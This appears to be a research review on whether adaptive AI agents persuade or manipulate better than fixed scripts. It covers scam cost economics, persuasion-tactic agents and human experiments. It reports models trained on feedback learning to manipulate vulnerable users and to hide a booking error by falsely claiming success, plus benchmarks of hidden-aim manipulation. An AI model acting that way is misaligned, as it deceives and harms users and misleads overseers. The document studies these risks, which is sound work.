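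A refusal also gives the agent some information about the donor. A fails with 70% of the first kind of donor and 90% of the second, so by Bayes' rule, the chance that a donor who has refused A is of the first kind is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or 43.75%. If the two attempts are independent once the donor's kind is fixed, B now has a 21.25% chance of success, compared with 18.75% for trying A again.

Switching from A to B therefore helps, but a script that always tries A and then B gets the same benefit, because the calculation uses only the fact that the donor refused. Over two attempts, this sequence persuades 37% of donors, compared with 35% for using A twice. To do better, an agent has to learn something from how the donor refuses, such as whether she disliked the sentiment or distrusted the doctor.

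If giving everyone the plain facts persuades 28% of donors, choosing between A and B does better only if 10 + 20*q* is greater than 28, so the agent must guess correctly more than 90% of the time. Even perfect choice among all three tactics persuades only 30% of donors, 2 points more than giving everyone the facts. V has fallen from 10 points to 2, although donors' responses to A and B differ as much as before. Adaptation can add little when a single message given to everyone does well. Such messages probably exist, since the largest experiments on political chatbots have found that supplying facts is the most persuasive tactic.

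### How much people differ in practice

The closest real measurement of V comes from political advertising. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed a range of video advertisements on two American policies to more than 23,000 people, then used the results to train a model that matched advertisements to viewers. In a second round with over 5,000 people, matching on a single trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Matching on more traits did not increase the advantage, which varied considerably between the two policies.

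An advantage of 70% can still be small in absolute terms. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 campaign advertisements and found that the average one shifted vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election. If policy advertisements move people by similar amounts, a 70% advantage would add 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

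Other tests have found no gain. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader over its best untargeted message, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found none for either tailoring or live interaction. Small gains could still matter in a close election. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching messages to personality would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000, but that figure counts people who rated a message as highly persuasive, not people who changed their minds.

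Better information about the listener could raise *q*. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people each had four conversations in a virtual-reality headset with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. However, only in the conversations with measurements did the researchers also tell the chatbot to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The chatbot asked fewer questions in those conversations, so the gain may have come from the change in style. Giving the chatbot another person's measurements would test whether reading the listener correctly contributed to the gain.

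V also gives every success the same weight, regardless of who the listener is or what they lose. An agent no more persuasive than a script could still do more harm, for instance by reaching more people or succeeding with those who have the most to lose.

### Cheap conversation

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that the main constraint on scammers was always the labour of persuading those who replied, rather than reaching people. They say a chatbot could do that work in thousands of conversations at once, in any language. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes how technical-support scams use automated messages to find people and on-call staff to handle the short, intense conversation that follows.

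Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a formula for the effect of cost. Approaching everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

where *d* is the share of people who would fall for the scam, *C* is the cost of each attempt and *G* is the net gain from each success. Suppose that a success brings in $1,000. If each attempt takes $20 of staff time, about 2% of people must be potential victims. At five cents an attempt, one in 20,000 is enough.

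In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid roughly five cents for the computing in one political conversation. Finding people to talk to cost far more. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, which brought the full cost to $3.68 each. At that price, the scam in the example needs one potential victim in about 270 people. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that debating everyone in a typical small American town would cost around $50, assuming all of them can be reached online. Holding conversations with 50,000 residents at Chen and colleagues' full price would cost $184,000.

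Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that chatbots work as well in the field as in the experiment, while advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect. The median expert in their survey expected advertisements to keep 14%. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

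An agent costs less than a human caller, but a mass email costs even less, so an agent has an advantage over a script only where conversation wins money that a message could not. Herley also points out that collecting the money takes effort for each victim. Financial records from scam operations could settle the matter. The argument is right if losses to conversational scams rise while the operations hire no more staff, and wrong if recruiting victims and moving money absorb the savings.

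### No need for expertise

A long deception used to require a skilled, or at least trained, person. A model has the textbook tactics in its training data, so an operator can give it a goal without knowing how to achieve it. In the Complex Systems episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, guest Manish Goregaokar expects people who felt too clever for crude scams to start encountering sophisticated ones.

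But criminals may already have had enough skill. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network whose human operators used ChatGPT and combined romance, fake investments, gambling and impersonation of the police, often within one scheme. Such networks can train their staff or give them good scripts, which also spare them from needing expertise. The case is ambiguous, though, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the operators' skill came from ChatGPT.

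An experiment could give novices and experienced fundraisers the same harmless task with a model, with a good script, and with neither. If the novices catch up only with the model, then adaptation is replacing expertise. Outside the laboratory, the sign would be small groups with no history of fraud carrying out long, competent deceptions.

### Recovery after suspicion

A scam letter cannot respond when a reader becomes suspicious. An agent can apologise, offer a plausible explanation or change the subject, and a person who would have thrown the letter away may keep talking to it. This could matter a great deal even if the agent were no better than a script at persuading people who never became suspicious.

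However, suspicion may be a weaker obstacle than this argument assumes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to the viewer's personality. The matched advertisements kept an advantage despite the warnings, even though they were fixed messages that could not respond to viewers' doubts. If people act on messages they distrust, an agent's ability to ease that distrust gives it less of an advantage over a script.

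The results of the headset experiment, which had 24 participants, suggest something similar. Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensors. Before this, participants had rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their signals than when it didn't. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points. The study found no clear evidence that the effect on their opinions also shrank. The disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the change in ratings. The sample was also too small to rule out a change in the effect on opinions.

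Researchers could test the argument directly by waiting until a participant voices a doubt, then randomly assigning either a reply improvised for that doubt or a standard reassurance of the same length. If the argument is right, more people should do what the persuader asked after the improvised reply. The argument fails if the two replies work equally well, or if the improvised replies create contradictions that people notice.

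### Wording that never repeats

Email filters and fraud warnings often depend on scammers sending the same text to many people, which gives defenders examples to learn from. A model can word every conversation differently. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites a study in which popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations they were given. Ashraf concludes that defenders should focus on the moment when the victim decides to pay instead of relying on detecting fake content.

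Varied wording doesn't require adaptation, however, because a program can rephrase a fixed script for every recipient without reading the replies. The filters may also have failed for reasons other than variety. The early weeks of a romance scam consist mostly of ordinary friendly talk, which a filter might miss even if every victim received the same messages. Scams also have features that rewording does not hide. In OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network, the stories varied, but the pattern of deception, including false identities and forged documents, stayed the same.

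To separate these possibilities, researchers could run the same filters on conversations that share an aim but use a repeated script, a script reworded each time, or an adaptive agent. If the filters catch only the repeated script, the danger comes from rewording. If they miss only the adaptive agent, it comes from adaptation. Filters that track payments and accounts might catch all three.

### Learning across conversations

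A human fundraiser learns from perhaps a few thousand conversations in a career, while a system can learn from every conversation that all of its copies have had. It can also use records of old conversations to estimate how well a new policy would have done, with a method Slivkins describes. The method requires that the system chose its actions partly at random and recorded the probabilities. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared, so the system can test a great many policies on one large archive.

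Learning has a price, which bandit researchers call regret: the reward an algorithm loses, while it is still finding out what works, compared with always taking the best action for each context. Slivkins shows that an algorithm that learns about each kind of listener separately can keep its total regret over *T* conversations to the order of

√(K × T × |X| × ln T)

with *K* tactics and |*X*| kinds of listener. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the average loss per conversation falls below V after about K|X|/V² conversations. In the charity example without the plain facts, that is 2 × 2 / 0.1², or 400. With them, it is 3 × 2 / 0.02², or 15,000. These are rough worst-case figures, but they show how quickly a small V makes learning expensive, and they assume that the agent can see which kind of donor it has.

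Testing also helps people who write scripts. Hewitt and colleagues found that an advertisement's effect typically differed from the average effect by about half of that average, and that theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which advertisements would do best. In their simulations, campaigns benefited from spending more than a tenth of their media budget on experiments. The benefit came from finding a better message for everyone, which raises the second term of V and leaves less to gain from adaptation. What worked also changed between 2018 and 2020, so earlier findings can stop applying.

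An adaptive agent's advantage also depends on feedback. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook can see who bought them, whereas a political campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. Scammers, like sellers, know who paid, so adaptation should help most in fraud and sales. The argument would be stronger if a policy trained on past conversations beat the best-tested script with new listeners and its lead grew with more data. It would be weaker if the lead stayed flat or vanished when the topic changed.

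### Finding the most vulnerable

An average can hide severe harm to a few people. If adaptation raised a scam's success rate from 10% to 60% among the 2% of listeners who are lonely or confused, and had no effect on anyone else, the overall success rate would rise by only one point, which many experiments would miss. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* similarly criticises research on digital campaigns for mostly measuring average effects. It cites a large field experiment in which a social-media campaign had no effect overall but mobilised particular groups. Training might even unintentionally produce a policy that singles out vulnerable users.

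Herley's paper offers the best argument against this view because it describes a fixed script that already finds vulnerable people. Most readers find an email about a fortune in Nigeria implausible and delete it. Those who answer are the most likely to pay, so the scammer's staff waste little time on anyone else. An agent that questions people to discover their weaknesses does the same sorting more slowly.

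The email loses many potential victims, though, and cheaper conversation could make it profitable to pursue them. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer ranks a potential victim above someone who isn't one 90% of the time, and a success gains nine times what an attempt costs. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of them. If only one in a hundred is, it reaches about 34%, because the scammer has to be choosier to avoid wasted effort. Cutting the cost of an attempt to a tenth raises that share to about 80%. An agent could also improve the ranking by asking questions, although Herley notes that scammers need many victims before they can learn to recognise one.

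Experiments can test this by reporting how harm is distributed as well as its average. Researchers would need to measure traits such as loneliness beforehand and name the groups they expect to be harmed most, because searching enough subgroups afterwards will turn up a few that seem badly affected. If an adaptive agent and a script have the same average effect but the agent's successes cluster among people already at risk, the agent is more dangerous. If the agent's successes are spread in the same way as the script's, this argument gives no reason to think the agent is more dangerous.

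## How agents are built to choose tactics, and how they do against simulated people

An agent that chooses its own tactics needs a list of tactics, a way to judge how the conversation is going, and a rule for picking the next move. If the agent learns the rule, it also needs a signal that separates good choices from bad ones. Since 2019, researchers have made each of these parts more elaborate. They have mostly tested the agents on simulated listeners, language models playing the person to be persuaded, because thousands of such conversations cost little and harm nobody.

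### Tactics labelled in human conversations

Researchers first needed examples of people persuading each other. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations in which one paid participant asked another to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children, and labelled 300 of them using ten strategies. Seven were appeals, such as reasoning from evidence or explaining how to donate, and three were inquiries, which are questions meant to build a relationship and help the persuader personalise later appeals. The collection also records how much people gave and how they answered personality questionnaires, which makes it useful for training. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), a chatbot used the same ten strategies in conversations with people.

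The strategies were poor predictors of who donated. In the original team's analysis of 252 labelled conversations, only one strategy, giving information about the donation, was associated with donating. Even that result could be due to chance, because ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) labelled all 1,017 conversations with three different language models to check that the results held up. The strategies again predicted donations poorly, and appeals to guilt were associated with less giving. Guilt may not have put donors off, since a persuader may resort to it when the other person is already refusing.

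### Naming a tactic in the instructions

The simplest way to build an agent from such a list is to name a tactic in the model's instructions. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* includes a test of eleven tactics. One model tried to convince another of a false fact, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). The attempt succeeded if the listening model then gave the false answer. In the main comparison, each of four models argued with a copy of itself over 1,919 such claims. These are the success rates for the three models that the researchers later trained:

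| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tactic named | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% |
| Best single tactic | 42% (scarcity) | 55% (repetition) | 76% (easy-to-read wording) |

Naming a tactic could help a lot, but naming the wrong one made results worse. The researchers sorted the claims into four subjects and found that the best tactic for these three models changed from one subject to the next, so they concluded that no tactic works best everywhere.

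But judging by their own figures, adapting to the subject would gain very little. Weighted by the number of claims in each subject, a persuader who used the best tactic for each subject would beat one who used the single best tactic throughout by about 0.6 percentage points with Llama, 0.9 with Qwen and 0.6 with Falcon. With GPT-4o, the fourth model, easy-to-read wording won in all four subjects, so the gain is zero. This gain is the quantity V from the previous section. It is tiny even where the winning tactic varies by subject, because the runner-up is usually almost as good. An agent that sorted claims more finely than by subject might gain more.

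### A separate planner

A tactic set by an instruction is fixed before the conversation starts. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) instead uses a small, separate model to read the conversation so far and pick the next action. A large language model then writes the reply. Developers can train the small model without changing the large one.

The planner first learns to imitate the choices in a collection of existing dialogues. Two large models then play the user and the assistant in many new conversations, and the planner adjusts its choices to maximize the total reward over each conversation. The total matters because a question that gains nothing now may set up a good argument two turns later. The fitness service's persuasion profiles could not account for such delayed effects.

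*Planning Like Human* (2024) adds a search step to this kind of training. Before choosing an action, the system explores several ways the conversation could continue. At this stage, language models play both sides of the conversation, and a further model acts as critic and assigns the reward, so no person's reaction affects what the planner learns.

### Training on which tactic worked

With preference training, a single model learns both to choose a tactic and to write the message. In the study of eleven tactics, the researchers had the three smaller models write messages for 3,000 further claims using different tactics, and recorded which messages succeeded. They then trained each model on pairs of messages about the same claim, one that had succeeded and one that had failed.

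The trained models still chose badly when nobody named a tactic for them. They succeeded with 30% (Llama), 41% (Qwen) and 70% (Falcon) of the claims, while the untrained models reached 42%, 55% and 76% with the best single tactic. Qwen did worse than the 44% it had managed before training. The models' choice of tactics also changed little. Llama, for example, relied mainly on the quality of its arguments in 71% of its messages before training and 67% afterwards.

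Training did improve some of the messages the models wrote when told which tactic to use. Llama's success with flattery rose from 21% to 34%, so it may have learned more about writing persuasively than about choosing a tactic. Qwen's results fell for eight of the twelve instructions. Overall, an operator would have done better to test the eleven tactics once and instruct the model to always use the most successful one.

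An experiment with real readers also found no benefit from preference training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages, first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments about public issues, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. To test the model after each stage, they randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of the three resulting versions, texts from GPT-4, or a neutral text. Each person read about ten political questions and rated their agreement before and after each text.

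Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change in agreement from 0.10 to 0.18 points on the study's scale (d = 0.30). The preference stage raised it only slightly further, to 0.185 points (d = 0.03). GPT-4's texts changed readers' agreement no more than the neutral text did, although the researchers had personalised them in the same way as the trained models' texts.

These results don't rule out that preference training can work. The preference pairs came from the same arguments as the stage before, so they may have contained little new information. The preference stage also used a learning rate at least ten times lower, which may have left the model almost unchanged. The texts were static, so the experiment tested whether training improves an argument, not whether an agent can learn to switch tactics when a reader objects.

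### Estimating the listener's personality

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built an agent that updates its estimate of the listener's personality at every turn. They trained it on the Save the Children conversations and 1,000 simulated ones. A small network predicts 81 numbers that summarise the listener's traits and values. A second network uses those numbers and a summary of the conversation to estimate the reward from each of 27 strategies, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest estimate. It then looks for a suitable line in the human conversations, or has a language model write one if nothing fits.

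In simplified form, the network learns from the equation

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of using strategy *a* when the conversation is in state *s*. It equals the immediate reward *r* plus a discount γ of 0.99 times the value of the best strategy *a′* in the next state *s′*. The reward is 0.4 times the listener's predicted agreement, plus 0.4 times the predicted donation, minus 0.2 times a predicted penalty for agreeing and then changing one's mind.

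Agents with the personality estimate generally earned more total reward than those without it, and the penalty reduced broken promises. But the reward comes from other small networks that predict people's reactions poorly. They explain 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement, and the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. An agent could therefore raise its score by exploiting errors in the predictors, without persuading anyone.

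The simulated listener, a small model called Mistral 7B, was also unreliable. In the published example conversation, the simulated donor agrees eagerly. When the agent asks how much the donor will give, the donor replies as though it were the fundraiser, suggesting an amount and describing what the money would buy. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may respond unrealistically and that they have no feedback from people.

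### Working out what the listener wants and believes

The agent in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first judges whether the listener is unwilling, hesitant or willing. It then states what the listener seems to believe, such as a doubt about the proposal's benefit, and finally chooses one of nine strategies. At each step it looks up similar moments in 404 labelled conversations. When choosing the strategy, it gives these cases a weight of 0.7 and the language model's own judgement a weight of 0.3.

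The researchers tested this on 100 further conversations. The small model Qwen3 8B, using their method, correctly identified willingness 73% of the time, beliefs 55% of the time and the next strategy 40% of the time. GPT-5 without the method scored 72%, 22% and 23%. Answers counted as correct if they matched the labels, and the strategy label was whatever the original persuader did next, whether or not it worked. The most common strategy, stating an opinion, makes up about 30% of the strategy labels in the data, so always guessing it would probably have scored higher than GPT-5 on strategy.

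The method may also benefit from seeing how the annotators labelled similar cases. In one example, a man preparing for an interview thanks a friend for her advice to study online privacy but isn't sure it is relevant to the job. GPT-5 rated him as hesitant, which seems a fair reading, but the official label is "unwilling" because the annotators' rules count expressions of uncertainty as negative. A system with 1,564 labelled moments to consult can pick up that convention, whereas GPT-5 had to guess it.

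Ma and colleagues did test their agent on people, but only six. Each volunteer chose five topics and talked with the competing systems. Five graduate students then judged the conversations, and found the new agent more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 43% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26%, with the rest tied. Against GPT-5 with instructions to reason step by step, the figures were 43% and 36%. That is impressive for a much smaller model. But the judges rated how persuasive the agent seemed, and nobody measured whether the volunteers changed their minds.

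### Manipulation that nobody asked for

All of these agents were built to persuade, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training for approval can produce manipulation as a side effect. They started with Llama 3 8B, whose safety training made it behave well in almost every case. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

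The simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice, or answers to political questions, and they rewarded replies that pleased them at the time. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. When a software error prevented a booking, the trained model hid the error by claiming success or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

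Assuming that every user rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the support conversations with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others seemed independent. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating everyone else properly.

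This supports the worry that an average can hide severe harm to a few people. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations with this model would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) would not have helped much either, because the manipulative models often scored no worse on them than the original.

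Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though in some settings the trained model switched to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning, it tended to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

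The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the users' descriptions, so the cues were probably clearer than in real life. The experiment shows that a model trained this way will find people who reward harmful replies if there are any, but it doesn't show how common such people are. The support conversations consisted of a single reply, so the model tailored its answer to facts it already had rather than changing tactics during a conversation, and this isn't adaptive strategy selection in the strict sense.

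Dalmiere and colleagues' later experiment with real readers bears on this only indirectly, because they set out to make their model persuasive. They included the conspiracy stage because the model did not follow an instruction to write more persuasively, even after a procedure to reduce its refusals. That stage alone was associated with a larger change in agreement than the neutral text (0.10 against 0.06). This hints that a model can become more persuasive without any training aimed at persuasion, but the difference was small, the researchers had not planned to test it, and conspiracy websites are themselves full of persuasive writing.

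### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Benchmarks measure how likely models are to manipulate in large sets of simulated conversations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, tested eight widely used models with the PersuSafety benchmark, which covers six unethical topics and 15 unethical strategies. Some of its cases have goals that seem harmless at first. The researchers tested whether each model refused harmful tasks and whether it avoided unethical methods once it had begun, and most models failed both tests. They also varied the simulated target's personality and the pressure on the persuader.

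*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4. Its 1,000 scenarios covered emotional support, consumer choices, life planning, public issues and decisions where the rules are unclear. In each one, the tested model received a goal hidden from the user, then exchanged four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. A GPT-4o judge rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation tactics, for a maximum total of 150.

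Four models averaged more than 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. They are also among the five strongest on a general leaderboard of model ability. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

The most common tactics were excessive praise, hiding one's real aim, and pretending to be weak or to concede, each averaging above 3 out of 10. Blunt denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. The researchers think that safety training suppresses such open tactics and leaves subtler ones, such as vagueness and reframing the user's view of events.

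The judge also rated the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its independent judgement, from 0 to 1. The most common tactics did not lower resistance the most. Emotional blackmail had the strongest association with lower resistance (a correlation of −0.81), followed by encouraging dependency (−0.73). Faked authority and invented facts were rare, but each extra point for either was associated with a drop of more than 0.1 in resistance. Feigned weakness was associated with slightly higher resistance.

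These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. They come from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual conversations. GPT-4o also played the user and scored the results. If it tends to make the user give in to certain tactics and to rate those tactics as manipulative, the two scores will correlate even if real people would not have given in.

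Yue and colleagues also found that tactics appeared in a typical order. Vagueness and agreement came early, false information and faked authority in the middle, and emotional pressure near the end. This order resembles a strategy, but a model could produce it without adapting to the listener, just as a fixed script could.

DeepSeek V3.2's use of manipulative tactics clearly changed with the goal it was given. When the researchers told it to steer the user towards an outcome or keep the conversation going, encouragement of dependency rose by 0.70 points and emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the same tactics fell by 1.41 and 1.03. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either instruction. For some models, then, much depends on the operator's instructions, which are easier to audit than tendencies learned in training.

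### Who listens, and what counts as persuaded

The studies differ a great deal in what they mean by success.

| Study | Listener | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* | Usually a copy of the persuading model | The listener gives a false answer to a factual question |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Predicted agreement and donation |
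| Williams and colleagues | Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o mini | A simulated thumbs-up |
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o | The judge's rating of lost resistance |
| Ma and colleagues | Six volunteers | Observers prefer the agent's conversation |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | 835 people, reading texts | Change in reported agreement |

Convincing a copy of Llama that a writer lived in Paris is very different from convincing a person to give up money. The model has no stake in the answer, no experience of being cheated and nobody to ask for a second opinion. Its "belief" is just the next answer it gives, which may change if the question is worded differently. In the study of eleven tactics, success rates dropped for all the models when the researchers reworded the question.

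Researchers sometimes check whether a simulated listener sounds human. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) gave three annotators 50 pairs of conversations, with a real user in one conversation of each pair and a simulated user in the other. The annotators labelled 48% of the conversations as human and 32% as simulated, and could not decide about the other 20%. These totals do not show how often the annotators were right. Even a simulated listener that sounded exactly like a person might not change its mind when a person would.

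### Do simulated listeners change their minds as people do?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this directly in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They built 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that changed the poster's view and one that did not. They then asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply would change their view.

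The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Half of the replies had worked, so the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models were too hard to persuade, such as GLM-4.7, which rejected many replies that had worked on the real posters. Others were too easy to persuade, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepted many that had failed.

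Part of this gap is probably noise. The poster may never have read some of the replies counted as failures, and another person might not have predicted the poster's reactions much better than the models did. But noise can't easily explain why the models agreed with each other far more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in new material. The models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, so a study's results can depend on how the researcher describes the listener's role.

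Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them for a rating after each of its messages to track how their views changed. They grouped 84 of these conversations by how the ratings moved. In 44, the ratings barely changed. In the other 40, they shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. The reasons for this drift are unknown, but a study that records only the final rating would miss it.

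The team then compared simulated listeners using a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Ordinary model listeners changed their views more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, a simulated opponent of governments' right to censor the internet went from 3% agreement to 92% after the repetition, but stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments.

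This casts doubt on the earlier result that repetition was the best single tactic against Qwen. An agent that learns from such listeners may learn that insisting is enough. Rankings of persuaders are unreliable for the same reason. Moore and colleagues compared six persuaders: five leading models and the useless repeater. The repeater came second when the listener was an ordinary model, and first when that listener was also given an outline of related beliefs.

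Moore and colleagues built a better simulator by calculating belief change outside the language model. Their system keeps explicit probabilities for the claim and a few related beliefs. It splits each message into separate arguments, shifts the probabilities according to each argument's relevance and style, and then has a language model write the reply. With this simulated listener, the useless repeater came last of the six.

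A language model that judged how human the conversations seemed gave the new listener 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulator. In predicting what a particular person would end up believing, the new listener had an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary simulator, a gap the researchers call too small to be decisive. The new listener also needs a separate map of beliefs for every claim, which would be hard to build for open-ended conversation. *Ψ-Bench* instead gives simulated listeners individual personas, because people differ in what persuades them.

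Models have limited ability to predict how real people will react, even when they see the whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people's conversations with AI, models' predictions of how far each person's belief would shift correlated with the real shift at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and were systematically too high or too low. Frameworks for detecting manipulative tactics did not track the size of the shift either. A benchmark that counts tactics can therefore rank models by their behavior, but not necessarily by the harm they do.

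*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that models yield to social cues like those in Cialdini's list, so they do share some human weaknesses. But these weaknesses may not be equally strong in models and people. In Moore and colleagues' data, people changed their minds less when messages relied more on the speaker's credibility, and the same pattern appeared in 750 conversations from an earlier experiment. Chen, Chen and Li had found that models give credibility too much weight. These are correlations, but together they suggest that an agent trained on simulated listeners would overuse appeals to authority.

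The opposite error is more worrying for safety. If simulated listeners respond too weakly to emotional appeals, an agent that persuades mainly by making lonely or frightened people feel understood could pass the tests.

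## Experiments on whether psychological tactics add to a hidden goal

Two teams have run experiments with people to compare an agent that has a hidden aim with one that has the same aim plus instructions to use manipulative tactics. In both, the hidden aim usually had a clear effect, while the tactics added little detectable effect.

### What a hidden aim does

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each person worked through three imaginary decisions. Some people decided about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others decided how to handle emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend.

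Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, an overpriced one with unneeded features, and a cheap one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were avoidance, venting and self-blame. The good option involved practical steps and support from others.

Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked with their agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent tried to help. The aim-only agent tried to steer participants towards one harmful option. The tactics agent had the same aim and a list of eleven established manipulation tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three agents had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

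A harmful shift meant that a person's favourite option changed from the good one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Decisions with a harmful shift | Neutral agent | Aim-only agent | Tactics agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the aim-only agent. The table uses the figures from the results section, which are more trustworthy because, unlike the abstract's, they add up to 100% with the shares for the other outcomes.

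A hidden aim therefore raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. It also removed most of the benefit of honest advice. In the financial decisions, people moved to the good option 32% of the time after talking with the neutral agent, but only 5% after talking with the aim-only agent. These effects are large, but the participants had nothing at stake, and someone who moves from one bad imaginary product to another may be no worse off.

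Akbulut and colleagues used real incentives and far more people. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, investment and health supplements in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the investment studies, people split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, while the model tried to push them towards one of the two. Among those who had first put most of the money in the other fund, 62% switched after talking with a model that had only the hidden aim, compared with 35% of those who read one-sided information cards. In the policy studies, the same model changed the minds of 46% of people who started on the other side, compared with 31% for the cards. But in the health studies, the model did slightly worse than the cards (41% against 46%).

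In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about money or relationships. The model had a hidden aim in four of the six groups. Some aims were harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot, and others were prosocial, such as encouraging the user to seek support from friends. Beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the harmful aims but did not move towards the prosocial ones. In the two groups without a hidden aim, beliefs moved 1.4 points.

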